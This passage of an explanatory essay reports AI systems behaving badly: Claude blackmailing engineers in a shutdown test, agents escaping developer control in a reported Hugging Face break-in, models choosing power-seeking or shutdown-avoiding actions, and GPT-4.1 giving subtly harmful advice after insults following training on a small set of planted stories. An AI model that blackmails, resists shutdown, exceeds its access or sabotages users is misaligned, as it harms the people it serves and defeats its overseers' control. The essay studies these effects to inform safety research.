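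Events in 2026 changed this argument more than the other three. Before then, the evidence that AI agents might break out of their limits to achieve a goal came largely from thought experiments and from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as the blackmail test. Now there are incident reports involving real servers. These don't confirm the rest of El Louadi's chain. Nobody has seen AI improve itself without people or overpower a society, and forecasts of either still depend on extrapolation and argument. It is now false to say there is no evidence that agents can do serious unauthorised harm, but lack of evidence remains a reasonable objection to anyone who gives a confident probability of extinction.

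### "Science fiction" as a way of not looking

Calling a claim science fiction can also let someone dismiss it without examining it. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. A hoax is a deliberate deception, but by then there were detailed public reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in eight weeks before Trump's remark. That incident didn't prove that AI will destroy humanity, and it was reasonable to doubt that it would.

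Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that by early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but he still opposed robust regulation. Politics as well as evidence may have changed his tone. The September remark gave listeners nothing they could check. A sceptical answer that people could examine would have been "The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they could evade a shutdown for long."

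### Whether stories teach AI to misbehave

The University of Cambridge article *From Homer to HAL*, about the Royal Society report, suggested that better stories could improve "the language and data that feeds into actual AI systems". The influence of stories on AI systems has since become a safety concern. A language model is trained to continue text. If it is given the opening of a story in which engineers plan to shut down an AI, the most common continuation in its training data may be one in which the AI fights back.

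Stories about AI rebellion might teach models to rebel, an idea that some researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment and others call hyperstition, a word for ideas that come true because people spread them. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei listing such stories among the reasons a model might rebel. In May 2026 Anthropic went further, blaming Claude's blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped popularise the idea, was more cautious, calling it still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

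In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled experiment. They trained four small language models whose training data differed only in its material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most material about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then answered thousands of questions by choosing between a safe action and a harmful one that would help the AI gain power or avoid shutdown.

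| What the model read | Harmful choices on situations covered by the invented documents | Harmful choices on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that the text about AI in a model's training data affects its choices, but weaker evidence that fiction in particular does harm. The filter removed more than 9% of the main training text, including news and technical writing as well as novels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing fiction. The extra documents about bad AI made no difference in situations they didn't cover. After all four models received the same further training in helpfulness and safety, the one trained on those documents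 chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. But examples of bad AI added only near the end of the first stage of training had a lasting effect.

The benefit of good examples was larger and lasted better. After the further training, when instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting as an agent.

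Anthropic has evidence from larger models, but it is less direct. When researchers gave the AI in a test scenario a name other than Claude, the model behaved worse. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about fictional AIs. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was designed to be about blackmail.

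That experiment shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. The LessWrong post makes a related distinction. Claude almost certainly learned how blackmail works from its training text in general, since it had to learn it somewhere, but Anthropic's public statement blamed one particular kind of text. The company's technical report is more careful and describes science fiction as the most likely source of the model's expectations about AI. Anthropic could test directly whether stories about evil AI caused the behavior by training two otherwise identical models, one with those stories and one without, and putting both through the blackmail scenario.

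Stories about people could also lead AI models to behave harmfully. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none featuring an AI, in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When those 100 stories were left out of the training, the rate after an insult was below 1%.

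The same research found that the model picked up habits more readily from helpful, polite characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful characters resembled the assistant it had been trained to be. If that also holds for fictional machines, a story about a kind assistant who turns nasty under pressure might do more damage than one about the Terminator. Removing every evil robot from the training text would leave that story in, along with most stories about blackmail.

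Some people have drawn a lesson for human writers. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement and concluded that a positive outlook had never been more beneficial to society. Finn's *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) responded to the same research by considering how to improve the stories AI is trained on. New stories could well help, but the experiments give little reason to stop writing about danger. Developers choose their models' training data, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

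Those good examples also depended on the warnings. Tice and colleagues had a model turn safety writing, including AI 2027, into questions about what an AI should do. They then generated documents in which an AI faces similar choices and acts well, often after considering and rejecting the harmful option. One question came from a passage in AI 2027 in which an AI plans to build a successor loyal to itself. The safe answer is to make the successor follow the developers' published goals instead.
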